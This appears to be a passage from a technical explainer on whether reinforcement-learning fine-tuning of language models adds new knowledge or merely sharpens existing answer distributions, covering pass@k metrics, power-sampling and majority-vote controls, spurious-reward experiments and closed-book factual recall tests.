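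Dragoi and colleagues suggest counting the questions on which a model succeeds in at least a share $\tau$ of its attempts, a measure they call Cover@$\tau$. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, \text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau$$

As $k$ grows, nearly all the weight moves to thresholds close to zero, where a question counts as solved even if the model rarely succeeds. On five tasks unlike the training problems, the starting model answered 14.9 per cent of questions correctly in at least 20 per cent of attempts, and this share rose to 22.7 per cent after GRPO. With the threshold at 80 per cent of attempts, the share rose from 1.1 to 12.0 per cent.

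A high threshold brings back the original problem, though, because sharpening then raises the score. In the earlier three-answer example, sharpening raised the top answer's probability from 50 to 78 per cent. At a threshold of 70 per cent, Cover@$\tau$ rises from 0 to 50 per cent, although the model has learned nothing. At a threshold of 10 per cent, it falls from 100 to 80 per cent. The threshold for judging reach should be just above the success rate of guessing.

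### What zero successes can show

If a model fails in all $n$ attempts, the largest chance of success per attempt, $p$, that is compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails 128 times, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, and a model with that chance would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. After 1,024 failures, the chance could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. Anyone claiming that training made an answer newly possible should therefore report this upper limit next to the fine-tuned model's success rate. A rise from below 0.3 per cent to 60 per cent is a much stronger result than a rise from below 2.3 per cent to 5 per cent.

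Combining results from many questions gives a tighter limit on a model's average chance of success. If a model fails all 512 attempts on each of 100 mazes, its average chance of success per attempt is below about 0.006 per cent, though its chance on a particular maze could be higher. This makes the maze experiment more persuasive than one unsolved maze would be.

The same calculation shows why a small test can give only weak evidence that a model gained no new knowledge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical RL training, compared two models on 30 problems with 64 attempts each. The base model solved 20 problems and the RL model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had missed. The team concluded that its training only sharpened the model, and cancelled a longer run. But if training had made a quarter of such problems solvable, a sample of ten would still show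 no gains about 6 per cent of the time. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that the sample was small and that the team did not test ProRL.

### Rare answers that nobody can pick out

A right answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it. In programming, a good set of tests can identify it. Users have no such check for most factual questions, and taking the most frequent answer would discard the rare correct one.

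Even a fairly accurate checker may not be enough to identify the right answer. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If only one of 1,000 attempts is right, the checker accepts that answer and about ten wrong ones, so a user who picks an accepted answer at random is right about 9 per cent of the time. If fine-tuning raises the right answer's frequency to 60 per cent, that user gains a great deal, even though the pass@k curves meet at large $k$.

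### Losing at large k without losing the answer

A fine-tuned model that falls behind at large $k$ may still contain the answers it no longer gives. In the three-answer example, sharpening alone put the model behind. Raising the temperature can recover some of the lost coverage, but it did not recover all of it in the matched-entropy test by Yue and colleagues.

Top-p sampling can turn a small probability into zero. Suppose the three answers are single tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A top-p setting of 0.95 keeps all three. Sharpening with $\alpha = 4$ changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02, and the same setting then removes the third answer, so no number of attempts will produce it. Yue et al. and Wu et al. both used a top-p of 0.95. Repeating part of the test without top-p would show whether the setting removes answers the model could otherwise give.

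The loss of coverage also depends on how developers train the model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* shows that training directly for pass@k is equivalent to multiplying the reward for each question by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the success rate the model would end up with. For $k = 8$, the multiplier is 3.8 when that rate is 10 per cent and almost zero when it is 90 per cent, so training concentrates on hard questions. Oh and colleagues instead raised the sampling temperature during training on tasks that the model kept failing. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, this increased the trained model's pass@128 from 55.0 to 69.7 per cent and its first-attempt success from 46.5 to 61.1 per cent. Its pass@128 was still below the 76.6 per cent measured before RL.

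An evaluator can also examine a lost question by taking a solution from elsewhere and measuring how probable it is under each model. Wu and colleagues did this with solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4. They used perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty and rises as the text becomes less probable. On AIME24 problems that only the starting model had solved, perplexity rose from 1.70 for the starting model to 2.12 for ProRL. On problems that neither model had solved, it rose from 8.76 to 14.91. The solutions to the lost problems were therefore less probable under ProRL than under the starting model, but still much more probable than the solutions to problems that neither model had solved.

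## Comparing against a control that only sharpens

Sampling the starting model many times shows which answers it could already give, but not how well it would have scored if it had merely been more certain. To find out, an evaluator can build a sharper version of the starting model from its own probabilities, without using any information about which answers are right. If this control matches the fine-tuned model, sharpening is enough to explain the gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measure the match with a recovery rate:

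$$R = \frac{\text{control} - \text{start}}{\text{tuned} - \text{start}}$$

Each term is a model's accuracy on a single attempt. If the starting model scores 40 per cent, the fine-tuned model 60 and the control 55, the recovery rate is 75 per cent.

### Four ways to sharpen a model

Greedy decoding is the control that takes the least compute. It sharpens each next-token choice as far as possible by always picking the most likely token. But each pick ignores the tokens that could follow, so the output can get stuck with a poor opening.

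Majority voting means sampling several responses and taking the most common final answer. With enough samples, this gives the model's most probable answer, as would raising the answer probabilities to an unlimited power. If fine-tuning only sharpened the answers, the original and fine-tuned models should give the same majority answer, so taking a vote with both is a useful check. On factual questions, the majority answer can be a common misconception.

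Power sampling draws whole responses with probability proportional to $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the starting model's probability for the response. Researchers usually set $\alpha$ to 4.

Training on the model's own likelihood goes furthest. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward for each response is the log-probability the starting model assigns to it.

### Why a low temperature is not enough

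Lowering the token temperature can favour a different answer from sharpening whole responses, as an earlier example showed. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the exact difference. Under power sampling, the probability of the next token is

$$p_{\text{pow}}(x_t) \propto p(x_t)^\alpha \, \zeta(x_t), \qquad \zeta(x_t) = \sum_{\text{continuations}} p(\text{continuation} \mid x_t)^\alpha$$

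Sampling at a low temperature uses only the first factor. The second factor, $\zeta$, is larger when a token leads to a few very probable continuations than when it leads to many improbable ones.

In the earlier example, opening A has probability 0.4 and leads to one certain answer, while opening B has probability 0.6 and leads to two equally likely answers. With $\alpha = 3$, the first factor is 0.064 for A and 0.216 for B, so sampling at a low temperature gives B 77 per cent of the time. The second factor is 1 for A and $2 \times 0.5^3 = 0.25$ for B. The products are 0.064 and 0.054, so power sampling gives A 54 per cent of the time. Sharpening whole responses can therefore change which token is most probable at a given step.

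Sharpening can also change which final answer wins. Suppose three chains of reasoning, each with probability 0.2, lead to the right answer, and one chain with probability 0.3 leads to a wrong one. Many very improbable chains share the remaining 0.1. A majority vote picks the right answer, 60 per cent to 30. Power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ gives the wrong chain 63 per cent of the probability, so the wrong answer wins the vote. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this effect in practice. In seven of nine combinations of model and test, switching from ordinary to power sampling lowered the score of a vote among eight responses, by up to 18.5 points.

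Yang and colleagues also show that the same exponent sharpens the response distribution far more on some problems than on others. For $\alpha$ close to 1, the divergence from the original distribution is about $(\alpha-1)^2/2$ times the variance of the responses' log-probabilities. The divergence is therefore about 25 times as large for a problem with a variance of 100 as for one with a variance of 4. An evaluator should try several exponents, since a value that barely affects the responses to one set of problems may badly degrade the responses to another.

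### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

Nobody can compute $p^\alpha$ for every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which repeatedly revises a draft. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature. The software then picks a random position in the draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version $x'$ in place of the old version $x$ with probability

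$$\min\left\{1, \; \frac{p(x')^\alpha \, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha \, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of producing $x'$ by rewriting $x$. After ten attempted revisions the model adds another block. Nothing in the procedure depends on whether the answer is correct.

They compared this with training the same models by GRPO on mathematics problems. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers.

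| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Power sampling recovered 87 and 86 per cent of the two Qwen models' gains on MATH-500. It used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though Ji and colleagues' method later cut the running time more than tenfold.

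A low temperature was enough for much of that recovery, producing 67 and 54 per cent of the same gains on its own. The wins over GRPO are less impressive than they look, because HumanEval tests programming, which the GRPO models had not been trained on, and GRPO hardly improved Phi-3.5-mini even on mathematics.

Training can build the same kind of sharpening into a model. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a method that trains a model towards its own power distribution without using any correct answers. With the temperature unchanged, accuracy rose by up to 23.0 points on MATH-500 and 27.3 on GSM8K. A model can therefore gain twenty points on a standard mathematics test without any outside information about what is true. The method works when the right answer is more probable than any single wrong answer but less probable than all the wrong answers combined.

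### Sharpening and task reward in one framework

A sampler and a training run differ in many ways besides sharpening. Mittal and colleagues removed most of those differences by using one reinforcement learning procedure throughout and changing only the reward and the reference distribution. One version rewarded correct answers, and another rewarded responses to which the original model assigned high probability. They trained two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters for 500 steps and one with 4 billion for 1,000 steps. They also tested beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable.

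| | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| Original, majority vote of 16 | 66.3% | 49.3% | 37.8% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8% | 46.3% | 27.6% |
| Beam search | 69.2% | 44.8% | 30.0% |
| Trained on own likelihood, best checkpoint | 63.5% | 40.9% | 35.4% |
| Trained on own likelihood, last checkpoint | 19.6% | 1.9% | 12.0% |
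| Trained on task reward, last checkpoint | 66.9% | 51.5% | 40.9% |
| Task reward, majority vote of 16 | 72.1% | 55.5% | 46.7% |

Mittal and colleagues conclude that sharpening gives limited and unreliable gains, while a task reward gives steady ones. The voting results support this conclusion, because voting with the trained models scores 5.8, 6.2 and 8.9 points higher than voting with the original models. Sharper answers alone wouldn't produce that difference, so the reward must have changed which answer was most common on some problems. Without this comparison, sharpening would seem to explain most of the improvement, since voting with the original model recovers 93, 83 and 73 per cent of the three gains from task reward.

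The power sampling results are weaker evidence. With $\alpha = 1$ the sampler should behave exactly like ordinary sampling, but it scored 47.7 per cent with Qwen2.5-3B, against 58.3 for ordinary sampling. On AIME 2024 it scored 22.4 against 29.5. Something in the sampler or its settings evidently lowered accuracy even without sharpening, so sharpening may not be the reason it failed on AIME.

### The bias towards short outputs

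Mittal and colleagues found that training a model with its own likelihood as the reward improved accuracy at first and then ruined it. The reward was still rising as accuracy fell, so the problem was the choice of reward, not a failure to optimize it.

A model trained to produce probable responses learns to stop early, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and every extra token lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a five-token reply has an average probability of 0.5 per token, and a careful 300-token solution has 0.95. The reply's probability is about 0.03 and the solution's is about 0.0000002, so the reply is about 150,000 times as probable. Raising both probabilities to the power $\alpha = 4$ increases that ratio to about $5 \times 10^{20}$.

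Mittal and colleagues tested this explanation by computing the reward over a fixed number of tokens, regardless of where the response ended. The last checkpoints then scored 60.0 per cent instead of 19.6 for Qwen2.5-3B, and 44.5 instead of 1.9 for Llama-3.2-3B. Mild sharpening was also less destructive than strong sharpening. When they trained Qwen3-4B towards $p^{1.25}$ with responses of any length, its last checkpoint scored 35.2 per cent on AIME 2024, achieving half the gain from training on task reward. Training towards $p^4$ left it at 23.0 per cent.

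An evaluator who trains such a control should watch response length and save checkpoints often. But picking the most accurate checkpoint requires labelled problems, so doing this adds a little information about correctness to the control.

### Borrowing one token in 25

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for the specific changes that produce the gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems, without supervised fine-tuning, and tested the base and trained models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They removed training problems that duplicated the 2022 and 2023 competitions. They sampled 16 responses per problem at a temperature of 0.6, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. RL raised average accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent.

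Over all 120 problems, power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ scored 10.9 per cent, no better than greedy decoding at 11.7 per cent. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from fine-tuning for three pairs of models, far less than Karan and Du found. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues measured the gain against a starting model sampled at temperature 0.6, so their baseline already included some sharpening.

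They then combined the two models in a procedure called RL-replace:

1. Give both models the same text so far, and find each model's most probable next token.
2. If the two tokens differ, use the RL model's token.
3. If they agree, sample the next token from the base model as usual.
4. Add the token to the text and repeat.

Only about 4 per cent of the tokens came from the RL model, yet accuracy reached 18.4 per cent, a recovery of 90.5 per cent (95 per cent interval 77.0 to 108.6). On MATH-500, the recovery was between 87 and 107 per cent for the three model pairs.

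Four per cent of an average response is still about 250 tokens, and each one affects everything the base model writes after it. Responses averaged about 3,200 tokens from the base model alone and about 6,200 under RL-replace, close to the RL model's 6,500. Choosing those tokens also required running the RL model at every step.

The first borrowed token was always "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with this word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent and recovered 35 per cent of the gain. The 35 per cent is a rough estimate, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6 per cent and the base model's score varied between 8.2 and 10.3 per cent from run to run. But a single word can't teach a model to solve competition problems, so at least part of the gain probably came from switching the model into a way of working it already had.

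In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept the opening word and used the base model's top token wherever the two models disagreed. This gave 14.7 per cent accuracy, only 1.5 points more than the opening word alone. Using the RL model's tokens at those positions added 5.2 points. Most of the benefit after the opening word therefore came from choosing different tokens, and little came from greater certainty about the base model's top tokens.

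Simple rules did not reproduce those choices. The RL model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" after certain headings lowered its accuracy to 4.5 per cent. Three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording in successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times.

Recovery rates cannot be added together as separate shares of the gain. The opening word recovers 35 per cent and RL-replace 90.5 per cent, but RL-replace already includes the opening word, so the sum of 125.5 per cent counts it twice. Even separate changes can overlap. If a clearer opening and a later check would each rescue the same ten problems, using both would still rescue only ten. Some changes may also work only in combination, so each would show zero recovery when tested alone.

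With 256 attempts per problem, RL-replace solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the RL model and 61.6 per cent for the base model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The RL model's choices are therefore useful even without its narrower range of answers.

### How much the failure of power sampling proves

A change in the most probable token doesn't by itself rule out sharpening, since sharpening whole responses can cause the same change. The case against sharpening in the AIME experiment therefore depends heavily on power sampling. But under power sampling, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent.

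Majority voting, a simpler control, did much better than power sampling. In the yearly results that Zhang and colleagues report, a majority vote among 16 base-model responses solved a total of 20 of the 120 problems, or 16.7 per cent. That is equivalent to 72 per cent of the RL gain. The RL model's majority vote solved 31 problems, so sharpening doesn't explain the whole improvement here either, but the claim that it recovers none of the gain holds only for power sampling.

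In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that these samplers don't sample from $p^\alpha$ with any realistic amount of compute. As $\alpha$ rises, Karan and Du's method accepts almost any more probable revision and rejects the rest. A faster method keeps 64 drafts and weights them by probability, but within 64 tokens only about eight still have meaningful weight. Talwar and colleagues conclude that both methods work as searches for probable responses.

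They supported this with a simple search. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable of 16 drafts and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, low-temperature sampling scored 63.1 per cent, the faster power sampler 70.6 and the simple search 70.0. On GPQA, the simple search did worse than low-temperature sampling, but picking the response with the highest average log-probability per token from 16 complete ones slightly outperformed the power sampler.

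Talwar and colleagues then trained models directly towards $p^4$, which brought them much closer to that target. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4 per cent on MATH-500 and 41.0 per cent on GPQA, compared with 75.4 and 35.1 per cent at a low temperature. On MATH-500, Phi-3.5-mini gained less from this training than from the sampler. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short outputs, a failure Mittal and colleagues also saw.

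An inexact sampler is still a valid control if it matches the fine-tuned model, because choosing responses by the base model's own probabilities uses no information about correctness. If it falls short, that is weaker evidence, since another way of sharpening might have worked. Running a majority vote and a simple search as well reduces the risk of wrongly concluding that sharpening can't explain the gain.

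### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Another kind of control keeps the training procedure but removes the information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points | 100% |
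| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 points | 93% |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points | 83% |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 points | 74% |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 points | 47% |

Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the model's training data. The four other rewards changed accuracy on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly didn't improve or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards, as the OLMo 3 model did when Clay and colleagues rewarded it at random.

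In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A token at 0.9 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08, so random rewards can favour whatever was already likely. This model already wrote out Python code while reasoning in 65 per cent of its responses, and training raised that share to over 90 per cent. Responses with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without it.

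Later work disputes this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to memorised test problems and finds no meaningful improvement from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) concludes that random rewards can help on uncontaminated tests too, and that lowering entropy is not enough to produce the gains. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

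Whatever its cause, a 21-point gain from rewards decided by coin toss means that a similar gain from real rewards, on this model and test, is poor evidence of learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that a model trained with RL should at least beat its starting model when the starting model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which is easy to test.

Majority-vote rewards come closer to pure sharpening. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that most rewards based on a model's own votes or certainty amount to sharpening its distribution. On a single problem, such training strengthens the answer that was already most common. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) notes that this helps only when that answer is right. Across many problems, the effects interact because the problems share one set of weights. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines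 whether errors in the votes push a whole batch of problems in a common direction, and describes the conditions for success as unsettled. A model could learn a sound method from problems where its vote was right and apply it where the vote was wrong. A majority-vote run therefore measures what training can achieve without outside answers, which may be more than sharpening.

### Full, partial and no recovery

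Full recovery means that the starting model's probabilities were enough to produce the score. The fine-tuned model may still have learned something. With Qwen2.5-3B, voting with the original model scored 66.3 per cent, nearly matching the 66.9 per cent from a single attempt by the trained model, but voting with the trained model reached 72.1 per cent. There is little reason to claim more than sharpening on that test only if the two models also score alike when both are sharpened in the same way. Even then, the training may be worthwhile, since one response takes much less compute than a vote among 16.

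If the control recovers only part of the gain from fine-tuning, that part is a minimum estimate of what sharpening can explain, because a better search might recover more. The remainder may include re-ranking and new knowledge, but also a better format or a useful opening word. A recovery of 70 per cent therefore does not prove that the other 30 per cent is knowledge. The recovery rate is also unstable when the gain is small. With a two-point gain, a one-point fluctuation in the control changes the rate by 50 percentage points.

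A control's failure to recover the gain is strong evidence against sharpening only if the control was sharper than the starting model and still wrote complete answers. The evaluator should check that its entropy fell, that its responses didn't become much shorter or more repetitive, and that setting $\alpha$ to 1 reproduces the starting model's score. If several controls pass those checks and none recovers the gain, training changed which responses the model prefers. Repeated sampling can test whether the model could already produce the right responses before training.

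## Testing factual recall on questions kept out of training

Most of the evidence on reinforcement learning so far comes from mathematics and code, where a higher score can reflect a better method or a longer chain of reasoning. A higher score on simple factual questions has fewer possible explanations. A model can't work out who founded an obscure record label, so it has to recall the name or guess it. If training on one set of facts improves a model's answers about a separate set, the training didn't supply those answers. The model must have become better at recalling what it already stored, at guessing, or at phrasing its answers so that they are marked correct.

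### The design

1. Choose closed-book questions, which the model answers from memory without documents or search. Prefer single-step facts with many possible answers.
2. Have both models answer directly, without any reasoning text.
3. Remove every test question whose fact also appears in the training data.
4. Sample the starting model many times on each remaining question, and sort the questions by how often it is right.
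5. After training, count in each group how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong.

Step 2 matters because reasoning before answering improves recall even on questions that take only a single step. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, ran the same models with reasoning on and off, mostly on such questions. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models, and in some cases nearly doubled it. They also replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was still 26.2 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent without reasoning. Training that only made a model write more before answering could therefore improve its recall of facts the training did not cover.

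For step 3 in *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) compared each test question with the ten most similar training questions. They then used a language model to check whether any close match asked for the same relation about the same subject. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia.

Their rule lets the two sets share answers. For example, the training set could include a question about who created Hermione Granger, and the test set a question about who wrote the Harry Potter books. Training on the first makes "J.K. Rowling" a more probable answer in general, which could help with the second even if recall hasn't improved. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used a stricter split in which no subject or answer appeared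 in both sets. They also reserved seven types of question, such as who founded an organisation, for a separate test.

The 2024 study also introduced a widely used method for step 4. It gave a base model, PaLM 2-S, each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per set.

| Category | Starting model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
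| Highly known | Greedy answer right with all ten sets | 24% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer right with some sets | 23% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, but at least one sample right | 17% |
| Unknown | No right answer in 170 attempts | 36% |

"Unknown" describes only what the model produced in those attempts.

### Reinforcement learning on direct answers

Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted the models to answer with a single entity, as concisely as possible. They used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to grade each answer right or wrong, and that grade was the reward. They trained on one dataset at a time, including PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects. Their results table labels the starting models "Base", but all three were already instruction-tuned. The table below gives accuracy under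 greedy decoding before and after GRPO.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Plain sharpening explains little of this. It hardly changes greedy answers that are a few words long, and a majority vote among 32 answers from the starting model scored only slightly higher than its greedy answers. Votes among 8, 16 or 64 answers did no better. The vote treated only identical strings as the same answer, so a right answer worded several ways could lose to a wrong answer that was always worded the same way. That is unlikely to account for a 16-point gap when each answer is a single entity.

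The starting models produced many more right answers when they were sampled more times. They often needed 16 or 32 attempts to match what the trained models achieved in one or two, and by 256 attempts the gap had narrowed greatly. The starting models could therefore already produce most of the right answers, which suggests that training re-ranked answers rather than adding new facts. But with 256 attempts, a model can guess some years or countries correctly by luck, so the narrowing probably exaggerates how much the starting models knew.

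Yang and colleagues then took the questions that the starting model got wrong under greedy decoding and grouped them by the number of right answers in 128 samples. On Natural Questions, training corrected about 52 per cent of those with 9 to 16 right samples and about 84 per cent of those with at least 65. With at least 65, the right answer already made up more than half of the samples, so sharpening the distribution over whole answers would be enough to explain the corrections. The group with 9 to 16 is more informative, because an answer with a probability of about 10 per cent is rarely the model's most likely answer, yet training made about half of them the greedy answer.

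Even among questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples, the repair rate was 6 to 13 per cent. Yang and colleagues infer that the model had stored some of these facts but strongly suppressed them.

Such questions were also surprisingly useful for training. When Yang and colleagues trained on equal-sized subsets, questions the model never got right in 128 samples produced 83 per cent of the full gain on average. Questions it got right 3 to 64 times produced 70 per cent, and easier ones 31 per cent. Yang and colleagues explain that rare right answers still turned up during training, which then reinforced them. But training sampled each question only 40 times. At a success rate of 1 in 128, the model would have a 27 per cent chance of getting a question right at least once, so part of the improvement probably carried over from other questions. Since the test shared no facts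 with the training data, the improvement on the test must have come from a general change in how the model answers.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

There is independent evidence that models store facts they can't readily recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage, two of which reversed the fact by asking for its subject. To pass each test, a model had to get more than half of its gradable answers right.

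GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. With reasoning, such models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, and a much smaller share of the facts they hadn't stored.

The definitions create part of this gap. Suppose a model has an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test. It will pass at least one of the two storage tests 99 per cent of the time, but all four knowledge tests only 66 per cent of the time. Results on real questions about the same fact aren't independent, however, and the definitions don't explain why recall failed more often for facts from less-visited pages. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-visited. Of those stored facts, it directly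 recalled 63.3 per cent from the least-visited pages and 84.6 per cent from the most-visited.

These results make it plausible that training could improve recall without adding facts. They apply less well to the models Yang and colleagues trained, because smaller models store far fewer facts. Gemma 3 failed the storage tests on 85 per cent of facts at 1 billion parameters and on 23 per cent at 27 billion. A model with 7 billion parameters probably lacks many of the facts it gets wrong.

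An evaluator can add the passage test to step 4. If the starting model can complete a fact in its original context, a correct answer to a direct question after fine-tuning doesn't show that fine-tuning taught the fact. A long passage may contain clues to the answer, so the test also needs some facts that the model can't have seen.

### Better guesses

A model can also answer more questions correctly by guessing better. It might learn in training to name a large city when asked where someone was born, or to choose a place in the country that the person's name suggests. These habits would carry over to new questions and would help even on those the starting model had never answered correctly.

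In the 2024 study, Gekhman and colleagues found that models correctly answered at most 3.2 per cent of unknown test questions after supervised fine-tuning. This may be lower than the 6 to 13 per cent repair rate because of the ban on shared answers, but they also used a different model, stricter marking and more attempts to decide which facts were unknown.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) tested recall with answers that are very hard to guess. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the code number for biological terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue in which "mitochondrion" is GO:0005739. After training on 400 terms, the model gave the right code for 5.8 per cent of 379 other terms that it had originally got wrong. It was more likely to give the right code for a term if at least one of 50 samples had been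 right before training, which suggests that some facts become easier to recall. However, a term counted if the model got it right at any of 20 checkpoints, so some of these gains may not have lasted.

The guessing rate can be estimated by marking each answer against the reference answer to a different question of the same type. If 5 per cent of a model's answers to "Where was this person born?" match the birthplace of someone else in the test, a repair rate of 6 per cent is weak evidence of recall. The starting and fine-tuned models need separate estimates, since training may change which answers they favour.

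### Answers that the judge accepts

Part of the measured gain can also come from a change in answer style. Yang and colleagues compared their judge with human markers on 100 outputs from before training and 100 from after.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge | 45 | 59 |
| Accepted by humans | 56 | 64 |
| Right answers that the judge rejected | 11 | 5 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the judge never accepted a wrong answer, which is good evidence that the models hadn't learned to fool it. But the judge's count of correct answers rose by 14 and the human count by only 8, so almost half of the apparent gain in this sample came from the judge rejecting fewer correct answers. If the same rejection rates applied to Llama on Natural Questions, its true accuracy would have risen from about 37.5 to 50.3 per cent, a gain of 13 points instead of 16. The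 sample is too small for a reliable correction, but it shows that the judge's scores overstated the gain.

Wrongful rejections can also place a question among those with no right answer in 128 samples if the starting model always answered correctly in a form that the judge rejected. A small change in wording after fine-tuning would then look like the recovery of a deeply hidden fact.

Three controls bear on guessing and style:

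- **Other datasets.** Training on one dataset raised accuracy on the others, except in combinations that involved SimpleQA. This makes habits specific to one dataset an unlikely explanation for the whole gain. The judge stayed the same, however, so a generally more acceptable style could also have carried over.
- **An exact-match reward.** Rewarding only answers that matched the reference text raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 1.4 to 3.7 points, compared with 12.7 to 16.2 for the judge's reward. If copying the form of the reference answers were enough, this reward should have worked well. Yang and colleagues attribute its weakness to how rarely the models earned it, which would also have limited any other kind of learning.
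- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Training on the reference answers teaches their form most directly. On Natural Questions it changed accuracy by only −0.7 to 2.6 points. On PopQA, though, it produced 76, 73 and 96 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning for the three models.

The PopQA result conflicts with Yang and colleagues' general claim that supervised fine-tuning doesn't carry over to new questions. Most of the gain on that test didn't require reinforcement learning and may have come largely from the model learning what kind of answer the questions call for.

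The lack of a consistent gain on SimpleQA is hard to interpret. The average improvement across all the tests was about 27 per cent of the starting score. For Llama on SimpleQA, that would be only 1.5 points, barely more than chance variation on 2,192 questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the models answering correctly too rarely to receive many rewards.

Re-ranking of stored answers best explains most of the gain on Natural Questions, though style probably inflates that gain. The evidence for deeply suppressed facts is much weaker because it comes from the questions where guessing and wrongful rejections matter most.

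### Reinforcement learning on reasoning for recall

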